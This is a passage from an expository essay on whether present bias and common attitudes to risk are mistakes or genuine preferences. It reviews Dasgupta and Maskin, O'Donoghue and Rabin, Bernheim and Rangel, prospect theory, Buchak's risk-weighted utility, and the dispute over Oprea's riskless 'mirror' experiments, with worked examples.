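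Sozou's account assumes that people value a delayed reward at its size multiplied by their chance of getting it. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* notes that this leaves out any dislike of waiting itself.

*Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) identified a more serious limitation in the account, which predicts the opposite of the saver's reversal. If the bank has survived the first 12 months, the saver has more reason to trust it. The chance that it will pay a year later is now 0.85/0.9, or about 0.94, so the $550 is worth about $519 and the saver keeps the deposit. Uncertainty about the hazard rate can therefore explain why people answer two questions differently on the same day, as in the 61-country survey, but not why someone returns a year later and asks for the $500.

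Dasgupta and Maskin attribute that kind of reversal to uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. They describe a blackbird that can watch only one bush at a time. Suppose the raspberries are worth 100 calories and will probably ripen in 10 days, while the blackberries are worth 125 and will probably ripen in 15. Seen from the start, each bush has a 5% chance of ripening on any given day before its expected date. Crows may also strip a bush first, at a constant rate of 10% a day. By Dasgupta and Maskin's formula, the raspberries are worth 50.0 at the start and the blackberries 55.5, so the bird watches the blackberries. If nothing has ripened after nine days, the raspberries are worth 90.9 and the blackberries 82.5, so the bird should switch.

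The blackberries lose their advantage because part of their value was the chance of a large early meal, and that chance shrinks each day the meal doesn't come. The raspberries also lose some of their chance of an early meal, but that meal would be smaller. A bird that switches has made no mistake and would gain nothing by committing to its first choice.

On Dasgupta and Maskin's theory, evolution gave animals urges that suit the usual case but misfire when rewards arrive at fixed times. In experiments with fixed delays, some pigeons that kept switching to a smaller, earlier portion of food learned to peck a key that removed the option to switch. A bank deposit also has fixed dates, so the theory suggests that the saver's withdrawal is a misfire. But Dasgupta and Maskin judge a choice by whether it maximises survival, and the saver may want other things.

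The explanations predict different behaviour:

| Why the person favours the present | When the smaller payment comes due | If both payments are guaranteed on fixed dates | Wish to be bound to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Switches to it | Still switches | Yes, if they foresee the switch |
| Unknown risk of never being paid | Waits, more confidently than before | Stops discounting for this reason | None |
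| Unknown date of payment | Switches if nothing has come early | An evolved urge may still cause a switch | Only after learning that the urge misfires |

A guarantee is a useful test because, as Cavatorta and Groom (2019) note, doubt about a promise adds to the discounting from pure time preference, which would remain even if everyone agreed that payment was certain. But the test can rule out only the explanations already listed. Rubinstein (2003), in *"Economics and Psychology"?*, argued that experiments like those used against exponential discounting can just as easily refute hyperbolic discounting, and that people seem instead to judge whether options are similar. A saver who sees 12 and 24 months as much the same, but today and next year as quite different, would choose by amount in the first case and by date in the second. *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* traces part of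 apparent impatience to people's uncertainty about which option is best for them, which would make that part neither a value nor an impulse.

### Taking the planner's side

Suppose an assistant has ruled out doubts about payment and is confident that the saver's β is 0.7. Many economists would judge the saver's welfare by setting β to 1 and keeping δ, a rule known as the long-run criterion. By that rule, the $550 is worth more than the $500, and the withdrawal is a mistake.

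O'Donoghue and Rabin call this the natural perspective in most situations, but they do so in a footnote, where they also admit that comparing welfare is "in principle problematic" for someone whose preferences change. Most of their results don't depend on this view. Suppose a chore takes 10 hours this week and one hour longer each week it waits, with a deadline in ten weeks. Someone with a β of 0.7 compares 10 hours now with 0.7 × 11 = 7.7 next week, and puts it off. If they wrongly expect to do it next week, they will repeat this reasoning every week and end up with 20 hours of work. Even with the discount, those 20 hours count as 14 in the first week, which is worse than 10. In every later week, they would be glad to have done the chore already, so the delay leaves them worse off from every point of view, including the impatient one.

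Here we can call the result a mistake without siding with the planner, because the damage depends on a false belief about what the person will do. The saver's withdrawal is different because the earlier self preferred to wait and the later self prefers the money, so no outcome is one that both would choose. Self-knowledge doesn't always help, either. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when the reward is immediate and the harm comes later, people who foresee giving in eventually may give in sooner.

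Bernheim objects that using terms such as "self-control problem" presupposes that the planner is right. He adds that people on their deathbeds tend to regret working too much and neglecting their families, and he wonders whether economists who favour the long-run criterion are "successful workaholics" who think everyone else should be more like them. Deathbed regrets are doubtful evidence, though. If Parfit is right that people care less about pleasures and pains once they are past, a dying person may undervalue what the work once brought, just as a saver who regrets a withdrawal may undervalue the holiday it paid for.

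In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), Bernheim and Rangel mention the argument that a choice made in advance is more trustworthy because distance protects it from temptation. They also mention the opposing view, that people over-intellectualize when they plan ahead, and conclude that choices alone cannot decide between the two. Unless there is a good reason to drop one, they would rather keep both the advance choice and the one made at the time in the welfare-relevant domain, the set of choices that an analyst accepts as evidence of what is good for the person.

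They call one option better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. With a β of 0.7, the saver who has the $500 in hand would wait another year only for more than 500/0.7, or about $714. By this test, a later payment above $714 is therefore better than the $500, and one below $500 is worse. Between those amounts, including at $550, the test does not rank the two options. That seems a fair account of what the choices show, but an assistant handling a withdrawal request still has to decide how to respond.

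### Do people want to be bound?

People who pay to restrict their own future choices seem to take the planner's side. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) tested this inference with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Participants chose between an unconditional $80 and $80 conditional on making a set number of gym visits over the next four weeks. The conditional payment could never yield more money, yet 64% chose it when the target was 8 visits, 49% when it was 12 and 32% when it was 16. Among people randomly assigned the 12-visit contract, it raised attendance by an average of 3.5 visits.

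Then Carrera and colleagues offered the opposite contract, which paid $80 only to people who stayed below the target. Between 27% and 34% took it. In a later version of the paper, they report that about half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. Accepting both is hard to explain as an attempt at self-control, and the researchers attribute much of the demand to errors in valuing the contracts. When they told some participants how often they had actually attended, and that members tend to overestimate their attendance, fewer of those participants wanted the contracts that rewarded going more.

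A less direct measure gave better evidence that people want to change their behaviour. Someone who expects to make 8 visits should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. If they would pay more than that for the incentive, they presumably want it to make them visit more, as well as wanting the money. On average, participants valued changing their behaviour at between $1.78 and $3.00 per extra visit, and the information about past attendance raised this figure.

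Carrera and colleagues estimated an average β of 0.55, whereas participants acted as if they expected their own β to be 0.84. If we take their forecasts at face value, participants mispredicted their own behaviour, which is much easier to defend as a mistake than the present bias itself. Even when the researchers counted present bias as harmful, the contracts left people who took them worse off by the equivalent of between $7.91 and $18.69 on average, partly because many missed the target and forfeited the money. Others put off their visits and crammed too many into the last days. A subsidy per visit achieved the same increase in attendance more efficiently.

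*When Commitment Fails* reports a similar problem in a savings experiment among people on low incomes. Clients chose their own instalment plans and penalties for missing payments. Savings rose substantially on average, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money. An assistant that offered the saver a penalty for early withdrawal could not assume that the saver had thought carefully before accepting, or that the penalty would help.

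### What happens when saving is automatic

Automatic enrolment does not require people to commit themselves in advance. Employers put part of each worker's pay into a retirement account unless the worker opts out, and many plans also raise the contribution automatically over time. Early studies found that many more people joined when enrolment was automatic, and a 2022 US law requires most new workplace plans to have both features.

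*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic contribution increases or both between 2005 and 2011. It compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before, and tracked what happened to their savings after they left the firm. Automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income, and automatic increases added 0.2%. The average effect across the firms was 77% smaller than the early studies' methods would have estimated.

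Much of the early gap closed because workers who had to sign up eventually did so, or raised their contributions. Many people left their jobs before they were entitled to keep all of the employer's contributions. In a larger group of 21 plans, only 43% of workers accepted the first automatic increase, and 29% accepted the third. People also withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts when they changed employers. The nine firms may not be typical, and records from the investment company Vanguard show that about 60% of workers accepted the increases. When Choi and colleagues used those higher rates, the estimated effect of adding automatic increases rose to 0.9% of income, still well below the estimates from early methods.

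These results weaken a popular argument that people who stay in an automatic plan must have wanted to save all along. Inertia keeps people in the plan, but it also keeps them out when they have to sign up, so staying put shows little about what they want. Many people did act, however, by refusing an increase or withdrawing a balance. Choi and colleagues mention a model in which present bias explains both the early success and the later leakage, since workers put off opting out and then spend the money once they can get at it. They suggest making savings from earlier jobs harder to reach. That would help people who withdraw on impulse but hurt those who have lost a job and need the money for rent. The withdrawals alone do not show how many people are in each group.

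## Are common attitudes to risk errors?

Economists disagree about how patient a person should be, but most judge attitudes to risk by one standard, expected utility, which weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. Each extra dollar can add less utility than the last, so a single cautious choice is consistent with this standard. To establish an error, a critic has to show that several choices are inconsistent with one another.

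### The axiom that people break

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility from a few axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four. Completeness means a person can compare any two gambles. Transitivity means someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity means that if a gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it. Independence means someone who prefers A to B also prefers a 25% chance of A to a 25% chance of B, as long as the other 75% brings the same result either way.

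Most of the dispute is about independence. Offered $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000, many people take the $3,000. Offered a 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000, many take the chance of $4,000. If u is the person's utility for each sum, and getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

and the second implies

0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000)

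Multiplying the second line by four gives 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first line, so no utility function allows both choices. They break independence because each option in the second pair is a 25% chance of the matching option in the first. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect, a form of the Allais paradox.

Random slips can produce the same pattern. Suppose a person values the certain $3,000 at 1 unit more than the 80% chance of $4,000. With the rationality parameter at 1, the noisy formula predicts that the person takes the $3,000 about 73% of the time. In the second pair the gap shrinks to 0.25, and the person takes the chance of $3,000 only about 56% of the time. An experimenter who compared only the two rates would report a violation, even though the person's underlying preferences obey the axiom.

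McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues drew attention to this bias in 2024. When they asked people to value gambles instead of choosing between them, they found no systematic effect. In *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply that noise can make a very wide range of average valuations compatible with expected utility. They prefer a stricter test, which counts a reversal only if most choices favour the safer option in the first pair and the riskier one in the second. In the models of noise they consider, noise alone cannot make most choices go against the underlying preference. Of 143 earlier studies, 41% showed the effect by this test and 7% showed its reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, the two were equally common, at 10% each. The effect seems real, but experimenters have mostly tested for it with the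 sums and probabilities most likely to produce it.

### Prospect theory's two curves

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured attitudes to risk more closely in 25 graduate students, who chose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts. From these choices they worked out the sure amount that each student found as good, or as bad, as each gamble. They then fitted a value function for gains and losses,

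v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

and a weighting function that replaces each probability,

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The exponent of 0.88 makes each further dollar count for a little less. The 2.25 is λ, the extra weight on losses, and the median student would not risk $100 on a coin flip for a prize below $202. The weighting function turns a 5% chance of a gain into a weight of 0.13 and a 95% chance into 0.79.

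| Gamble | Average result | Median student's sure equivalent | Equivalent by the formulas | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | +$5 | +$14 | +$10 | Seeks risk |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | +$95 | +$78 | +$77 | Avoids risk |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 | Avoids risk |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$83 | Seeks risk |

Tversky and Kahneman call this the fourfold pattern, and 22 of the 25 students showed all four parts of it. The same curves produce the common ratio effect. Cutting a chance of winning from 100% to 80% lowers its weight from 1 to 0.61, but cutting it from 25% to 20% lowers the weight only from 0.29 to 0.26.

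The curves describe choices but don't explain them. The economist Ryan Oprea has since found much the same pattern in tasks that involve no risk, though other researchers dispute this result.

### What follows from refusing a small bet

Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however wealthy they were. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if this person maximises expected utility, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning a prize, no matter how large the prize is.

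The proof assumes that no dollar adds more utility than the one before it. Let c be the utility of the last $100 the person owns. Because they refuse the bet, the next $110 is worth at most c. If they had that $110, they would refuse the bet again, so the following $110 is worth no more than the $100 they would then be risking. That $100 is the top part of the $110 just gained, and is worth at most 10/11 of c. The limit falls by the same fraction with every further $110, so even an endless series of gains is worth no more than

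c × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11c

Losses grow in the other direction. The first $200 lost costs at least 2c, the next $200 at least 1.1 times that, the next at least 1.21 times, and so on. Losing $1,000 therefore costs at least

2c × (1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641) ≈ 12.2c

and no prize can make up for it. An assistant that fitted an expected utility function to a saver's refusals of small bets would keep the saver out of any investment with an even chance of losing $1,000, however large the possible return.

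Some people conclude that the refusals are a mistake. The bet gains $5 on average, and small risks come up throughout life. Someone who took 1,000 such bets would gain $5,000 on average, with about a 7% chance of losing money overall. Others conclude that expected utility misdescribes what people care about. A person with a λ of 2, who otherwise values every dollar equally, refuses the small bet but will risk $1,000 for anything over $2,000. These choices aren't absurd, but they do require measuring gains and losses from a reference point, as prospect theory does, instead of measuring total wealth.

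Rabin's theorem does not support one lesson over the other, and the two are compatible, since a person can care about losses and still be foolish to count each one separately. The theorem's premise is also false for many people. Most of the Americans in Chapman and colleagues' study accepted a bet that loses money on average, so they would presumably have accepted Rabin's bet eagerly.

### Do the axioms bind everyone?

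People can break the axioms and still be obliged to follow them. In *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed distinguishes reading the axioms that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954 as descriptions of actual choices from reading them as recommendations. Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle: if two options give the same result in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them.

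Tversky and Kahneman put the principle to 156 money managers, using the change in the Dow Jones index by the next day's close.

| Option | Change below 30 points | 30 to 35 points | Above 35 points | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 68% |
| First choice, riskier | $25,000 | $0 | $75,000 | 32% |
| Second choice, safer | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 23% |
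| Second choice, riskier | $0 | $0 | $75,000 | 77% |

Within each choice, the options pay the same if the change is below 30 points. With that column covered up, the first choice and the second are identical. Yet 53% of the managers took the safer option first and the riskier one second. The case for calling this an error is strong, because it is hard to see why money that a person will get either way should affect what they do. A defender can answer that the column does matter, because in the first choice it makes the safer option certain. (Researchers have also asked whether people change their choices once they see the axiom.)

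A second argument for the axioms is that people who violate them can lose money because of their preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines a money-pump argument as one in which an otherwise rational person would pay for something they could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices they would face.

For example, someone who shows the common ratio effect might enter a draw that gives them a 25% chance to choose between a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. Before the draw, they plan to take the gamble, because they prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. But they foresee that if they get through, they will take the certain $3,000. They would therefore pay a small fee to have that option removed, although following the plan would have cost nothing. They would also turn down free information, since they would rather choose before learning the result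 of the draw than after.

Paying the fee looks reasonable for someone who cannot trust themselves to follow the plan. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts this kind of point but replies that the money pump is an objection to the preferences that make paying reasonable. The book claims to give compelling arguments of this sort for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. It also rejects the suggestion that a resolute person could escape the money pump by sticking to the plan.

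These arguments assume that only what can still happen should affect a choice. On that assumption, someone who has come through the draw must ignore the 75% chance they had of getting nothing. But a person who rejects independence already thinks that what happens in other cases can matter, so they have little reason to accept the assumption. Gustafsson adds in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* that different versions of independence need different assumptions to defend them. The arguments show that violating independence can leave a person worse off, but whether it is also irrational depends on a premise that person can deny.

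### Caution as a third ingredient of choice

Some people avoid risk for a reason that expected utility theory cannot represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one certain cup to an even chance of none or two. The first cannot tolerate a second cup. The second would enjoy it as much as the first cup, but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Under expected utility theory, both choices imply that the second cup adds less utility than the first. A value learner that assumed the theory would conclude that the second drinker does not much want another cup, and might not pour one even when there was plenty of coffee.

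The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that the second drinker is rational. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, adds a risk function r to utilities and probabilities. With outcomes ordered from worst to best, a gamble is worth

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

where P₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or better, P₃ the probability of getting x₃ or better, and so on. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p², each improvement on the worst outcome counts for less than its probability.

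Buchak's example is a choice between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a risky start-up.

| Result of joining the start-up | Added utility | Probability of doing at least this well | Contribution if r(p) = p | Contribution if r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It fails | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate success | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.92 |
| Great success | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Amazing success | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
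| Total | | | 4.01 | 3.10 |

An expected utility maximiser joins the start-up, while the more cautious person takes the job. Using p² is equivalent to imagining two independent runs of the gamble and taking the average of the worse of the two results, which makes the cautious attitude easier to recognise.

Buchak thinks people have to decide for themselves how much weight to give to doing badly, because how much they want each outcome and how likely it is don't settle the matter. Following expected utility theory is only one possible choice. She also proves that anyone who satisfies a weaker set of axioms than expected utility theory's can be represented as following her formula.

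The formula can fit the choices that violate independence, but only with some risk functions. Squaring the probabilities fails because it gives the same preference in both common ratio pairs, since 0.8² equals 0.2²/0.25². The function r(p) = p/(2 − p) fits the choices if utility is proportional to money. An 80% chance of $4,000 is then worth $2,667, less than the certain $3,000. In the second pair, a 20% chance of $4,000 is worth $444, more than the $429 for a 25% chance of $3,000.

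### Objections to Buchak

Many defenders of expected utility think Buchak's addition to it is unnecessary. Getting nothing after turning down a certain $3,000 may be worse than just getting nothing, because of the regret. Suppose the utilities of $3,000 and $4,000 are 3 and 4, and regret costs 2. An 80% chance of $4,000 is then worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.8, which is less than 3. In the second pair neither option is certain, so this regret doesn't arise, and a 20% chance of $4,000 (0.2 × 4 = 0.8) beats a 25% chance of $3,000 (0.25 × 3 = 0.75). *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows formally that if outcomes include what might have been, the usual choices need not break independence.

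This defence can justify too much, because almost any choice obeys the axioms if its outcomes are described in enough detail. Ordinary regret is also a poor explanation of the money managers' choices. In both choices, the riskier option left them $25,000 worse off than the safer one if the index changed by 30 to 35 points, so regret over that loss cannot explain why they switched. Anyone who uses this defence has to say that giving up certainty is bad in itself. Buchak argues separately that her theory is more than expected utility with outcomes described in greater detail.

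The most widely discussed charge against theories like Buchak's is that people who follow them will abandon their own plans and end up worse off, as in the draw for $3,000. She answers that none of these arguments shows expected utility maximisers to be the only rational people. Philosophers who reject expected utility generally either deny that their theory leads to the supposed bad result, or accept the result and deny that it is irrational. The second defence seems right for paying the fee, which buys a gamble the person wants and cannot otherwise count on getting, but it is harder to accept that refusing free information is rational.

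Small bets raise a different problem for Buchak's theory. If utility is proportional to money and r(p) = p², Rabin's bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −$47.50, so the person refuses it. They will still risk $1,000 at even odds for a gain above $3,000, which avoids Rabin's absurd result. But they would value a package of 1,000 Rabin bets at about $3,100. Buchak wants outcomes to include everything the person cares about, and a life contains many small risks, so her theory should assess each one together with the others. It therefore supports caution about a career or a life's savings much better than it supports refusing one small bet.

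Someone can reject expected utility without accepting Buchak's replacement. *Rational risk‐aversion* (Bottomley and Williamson, 2023) argues that expected utility prohibits reasonable preferences, but also criticizes her theory.

### Which parts of the pattern have defenders?

Few people defend choices that change with the wording of the options. Suppose someone receives $100 and then chooses between another $50 and an even chance of another $100. Now suppose they receive $200 instead and choose between losing $50 and an even chance of losing $100. Both choices are between $150 for certain and an even chance of $100 or $200. The median student in Tversky and Kahneman's study valued an even chance of winning $100 at $36, and an even chance of losing $100 at −$42. If that student judged each offer as a gain or loss from the money already in hand, they would take the certain $150 in the first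 case and gamble in the second.

A person who does not notice that the offers are the same has misunderstood something they have the information to work out, which is close to Bernheim's definition of a mistake. An assistant can therefore call the two choices inconsistent without judging the person's aims, but it cannot tell from them whether the person would rather be cautious or take the gamble.

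Overweighting small probabilities, which makes both lottery tickets and insurance attractive, is harder to classify as an error or a genuine value. Buchak's formula requires only that the risk function r never fall as the probability rises, so it can give extra weight to the best outcomes as well as the worst. But it has no separate rule for losses, so it does not justify preferences that change when the same money is described as a loss instead of a gain.

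Caution about large risks has the most serious defence, but it presents a value learner with the original problem again. For gains, Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function enters their formula exactly as r enters Buchak's. A learner could fit one curve to the job-seeker's choices and use it in either formula. If it treats the curve as a distortion in the planner, it will recommend the start-up, because 4.01 is more than 4. If it treats the curve as the job-seeker's own attitude to risk, it will recommend the stable job.

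## Can experiments tell mistakes from preferences?

An experimenter can remove the risk from a task, keep everything else the same, and see whether people still choose as they did before. If they do, a dislike of risk cannot be the whole explanation. Watching the job-seeker make more career choices would not show which interpretation of the curve is right.

### Gambles with the risk removed

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes. In one task, 90 boxes hold $25 each and the other 10 are empty. Under the lottery rule, the experimenter opens one box at random and pays out its contents, so the set offers a 90% chance of $25. Under the other rule, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the experimenter adds up the money in all the boxes and pays out one hundredth of the total, which is always 90 × $25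 / 100 = $22.50.

Someone who dislikes the chance of getting nothing may reasonably value the lottery at $19. That reason doesn't apply to the mirror, so a person who takes $19 instead gives up $3.50 and gains nothing in return, whatever their attitude to risk.

Each participant valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors, with the order of the two halves randomised. For most tasks, they chose between the boxes and a sure amount on each row of a list, with the sure amount rising by $1 a row. The main version had 184 participants. Another 303 took part in three variants, one with easier arithmetic, one with a different way of stating values and one with university students. The total of 673 also includes 186 people from an earlier run of the main version, which Oprea repeated because of a typo in the instructions.

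The fourfold pattern was about as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. People overvalued the mirrors of unlikely gains and undervalued the mirrors of likely ones, and they exaggerated unlikely losses and played down likely ones.

Oprea's participants also showed loss aversion, turning down sure gains. For example, if half the boxes hold −$10 and half hold $18, the mirror pays (18 − 10)/2 = $4 for certain, but someone who gives losses twice the weight of gains even here will prefer $0.

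People who showed these patterns strongly in mirrors also tended to show them strongly in lotteries. Oprea infers that people use the same mental shortcuts in both, and that much of what economists call an attitude to risk is a mistake people make because gambles are hard to value. He concludes that welfare analysis and policy should not accommodate such mistakes.

### Did people understand the mirrors?

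Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data and reached a very different conclusion. Wu announced their critique in February 2025 and a revised version that July, in a thread on a decision theorists' mailing list titled *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* (Wu, 2025).

Before each half of the experiment, participants had answered four questions about a set of boxes, half containing $16 and half empty. The chance of getting $16 is 50% for the lottery and zero for the mirror, which always pays $8. Three quarters of the participants got at least one question wrong. Among those who answered every question correctly, the median participant valued the mirrors at what they paid and the lotteries much as prospect theory predicts.

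On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn also counted people who valued a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25. About 3% of participants in earlier studies did this, compared with 21% in Oprea's. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* (Sohn, 2025) reports that 55% of participants made the equivalent error with mirrors and that everyone else came much closer to the correct values. The 21% and 55% figures probably use different definitions, but both are high for such an easy comparison.

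Careless answers can produce the fourfold pattern without any help from shortcuts or attitudes to risk. Suppose 70% of people value every mirror correctly and 30% answer at random between $0 and $25, for an average of $12.50. The mean value of the 10% mirror, which pays $2.50, is then

0.7 × 2.50 + 0.3 × 12.50 = $5.50

and the mean value of the 90% mirror, which pays $22.50, is

0.7 × 22.50 + 0.3 × 12.50 = $19.50

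The unlikely gain looks overvalued and the likely one undervalued, though the median answer is correct for both. The same careless people would presumably also answer at random about lotteries, which could explain why errors in the two halves are correlated.

Oprea disputes both the choice of statistic and the reading of the questions. His *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* (Oprea 2025) shows that even among people who answered every question correctly, mean valuations of the mirrors depart from the true values in the direction of prospect theory and still correlate with valuations of the lotteries. His *Reply to Data Colada 125* adds that mistakes in this direction are about three times as common as mistakes in the other direction, which the median conceals. This ratio is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who picks a number at random between $0 and $25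 is three times as likely to overvalue the 25% mirror, which pays $6.25, as to undervalue it.

Oprea's defence of the questions is stronger. He wrote them to teach people the rules, so participants could keep guessing until they were right and had no incentive to be right first time. The error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half over the sequence, so many of those who made mistakes early may have understood the rule by the time the real tasks began. Oprea thinks the errors mostly show low effort. People who made more of them also valued lotteries further from their average payoff, which cannot be explained by people mistaking mirrors for lotteries.

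Each side's preferred statistic is valid in itself. Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, points out that the mean is the right figure for someone who wants to know what they could earn by selling 100 lotteries, but this dispute is about how many people behave in a certain way. Only about 3% of the participants who made no errors valued the 10% mirror close to the mean.

Wu also ran a new experiment in which people chose between two options. Random answers push such choices towards an even split, so random answers alone cannot create the pattern. According to Data Colada, people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when the gambles were real, but showed no such difference with mirrors. The result doesn't fit prospect theory perfectly, since only half took the 10% gamble.

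The critics seem to be right that people value mirrors and lotteries much less similarly than Oprea's averages suggest. But some people who answered every question correctly still misvalued the mirrors in the predicted direction. Leftover confusion or the shortcuts Oprea describes might explain this.

### What would a perfect match prove?

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts Oprea's basic finding but rejects his inference from it. Kahneman and Tversky never confined their theory to risk. They based its curves partly on how people perceive brightness, loudness and temperature, so finding the same curves in riskless tasks supports the theory. They also wrote in 1979 that departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences", so they already considered the pattern irrational without the evidence from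 Oprea's mirrors.

Part of the disagreement is about what "preference" means. Oprea reserves the word for the ranking that should count towards a person's welfare, while economists usually mean whatever ranking the person's choices reveal, sensible or not. Wakker argues that the claim that these patterns are not true preferences repeats what Kahneman and Tversky said, if "preference" is used in Oprea's sense. Wakker argues that the claim is false in the usual sense, because a preference about risk can have something in common with other preferences and still be a preference about risk. In *Reply to Data Colada 124*, Oprea denies that he was rejecting prospect theory, which he regards as a description whose meaning has long been unclear.

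Wakker and Oprea both treat the curves as irrational, but Wakker's case depends on accepting expected utility as the standard. Buchak does not accept it, and mirrors cannot settle whether Wakker or Buchak is right, because a mirror involves no risk. If the job-seeker valued every mirror correctly and still preferred the stable job, we could rule out arithmetic mistakes with guaranteed amounts as the cause, but we still wouldn't know whether the caution was a considered attitude toward risk or some difficulty that arises only when outcomes are uncertain.

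A perfect match would also not show that disliking real risks is an error, because people who mistake a mirror for a lottery will apply their ordinary dislike of risk to it. Their valuation of the mirror is then wrong because they have misunderstood what they are valuing.

### The same test for time

Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Oprea applied the idea to discounting in *Complexity and Time* (2025). They asked people to value sums that the experimenters would pay immediately, after shrinking them by a fixed percentage several times in place of a delay. The valuations still showed hyperbolic patterns.

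For example, suppose $50 shrinks by 4% at each step, leaving $48 after one step and about $30.60 after 12. Someone who guesses these amounts and adjusts too little for the number of steps might say $42 and $33. If each step were a month's wait, those answers would imply a loss of 16% in the first month but only about 3.4% a month over the whole year. An economist would interpret this as steep impatience about the near future, even though the task involved no waiting.

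A shortcut like this could explain both the saver's answers on the first day and the withdrawal a year later, because the saver would misjudge a 12-month wait in the same way each time. But the shortcut makes short delays seem worse than they are and long ones less bad than they are, so neither the patient plan nor the withdrawal would be a safe guide to what the saver wants.

Enke and colleagues also asked people how sure they were of their answers. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) note in *When Are Decisions Improvable* that the case for calling hyperbolic discounting of money a mistake rests partly on its correlation with low confidence. Whether low confidence is evidence of a mistake depends on what people mean when they report it.

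### Three tests with three verdicts

Bernheim and colleagues call a choice improvable if someone with the same aims and information but perfect reasoning would choose differently. They prefer this term to "mistake" because a person who wants to save effort may be right to use a rough shortcut, even though a better reasoner could improve on the result.

They compared three ways of finding improvable choices:

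- Checking understanding, by asking people to state the odds and prizes of each option.
- Asking for confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, and distrusting choices with low ratings.
- Matching patterns, by looking for the same behaviour in a similar task with an objectively correct answer, as Oprea did with mirrors.

When analysts flag a choice as a mistake, they drop it from the welfare-relevant domain, the set of choices used to judge what is good for a person. A choice that passes a test may still be a mistake that the test did not detect. For that reason, Bernheim and colleagues worry more about tests that flag good choices than about tests that miss bad ones, especially if a government means to overrule the flagged choices.

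Their experiments covered more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In the basic task, people chose between a sure sum and a gamble that paid $30 if a ticket drawn from a bag was the right colour. The sure sum was always $1 more or $1 less than the gamble's average, so against a 50% chance of $30 it was either $16 or $14. Each version came up about equally often, so someone who cared only about the average would have taken the sure sum about half the time. To produce the common ratio effect, the researchers also offered versions in which the chances of winning were a fifth as large. In the risk-free tasks, every ticket in a bag paid the same, but people had to work out at least one of the payments from a formula such as 0.5 × $30.

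In the table below, the common ratio effect is how often people chose the safer option in the basic task minus how often they chose it when the chances were a fifth as large, in percentage points.

| Test | Comparison | Chose the safer option | Common ratio effect | What an analyst would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Correct description against incorrect | 75% against 67% | 15 against 8 | Neither pattern comes from misunderstanding |
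| Confidence | Rating of 50 or more against below 50 | 78% against 43% | 19 against −15 | People err when they do not show the patterns |
| Matching | With risk against without | 76% against 64% | 17 against 14 | Both patterns are errors |

The same caution over small stakes therefore passes one test, fails another, and appears to be a sign of good decision-making on the confidence test.

The understanding check is the most trustworthy of the three, but passing it is still weak evidence that a choice wasn't a mistake. In the risk-free tasks, where one option always paid more, about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had described both payments accurately and then took the smaller one. They tended to avoid the option they had to calculate, perhaps because they didn't trust their arithmetic. People can misunderstand more about a gamble than about a sure payment, so the check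 probably misses even more mistakes when the choices involve risk.

### What people mean by low confidence

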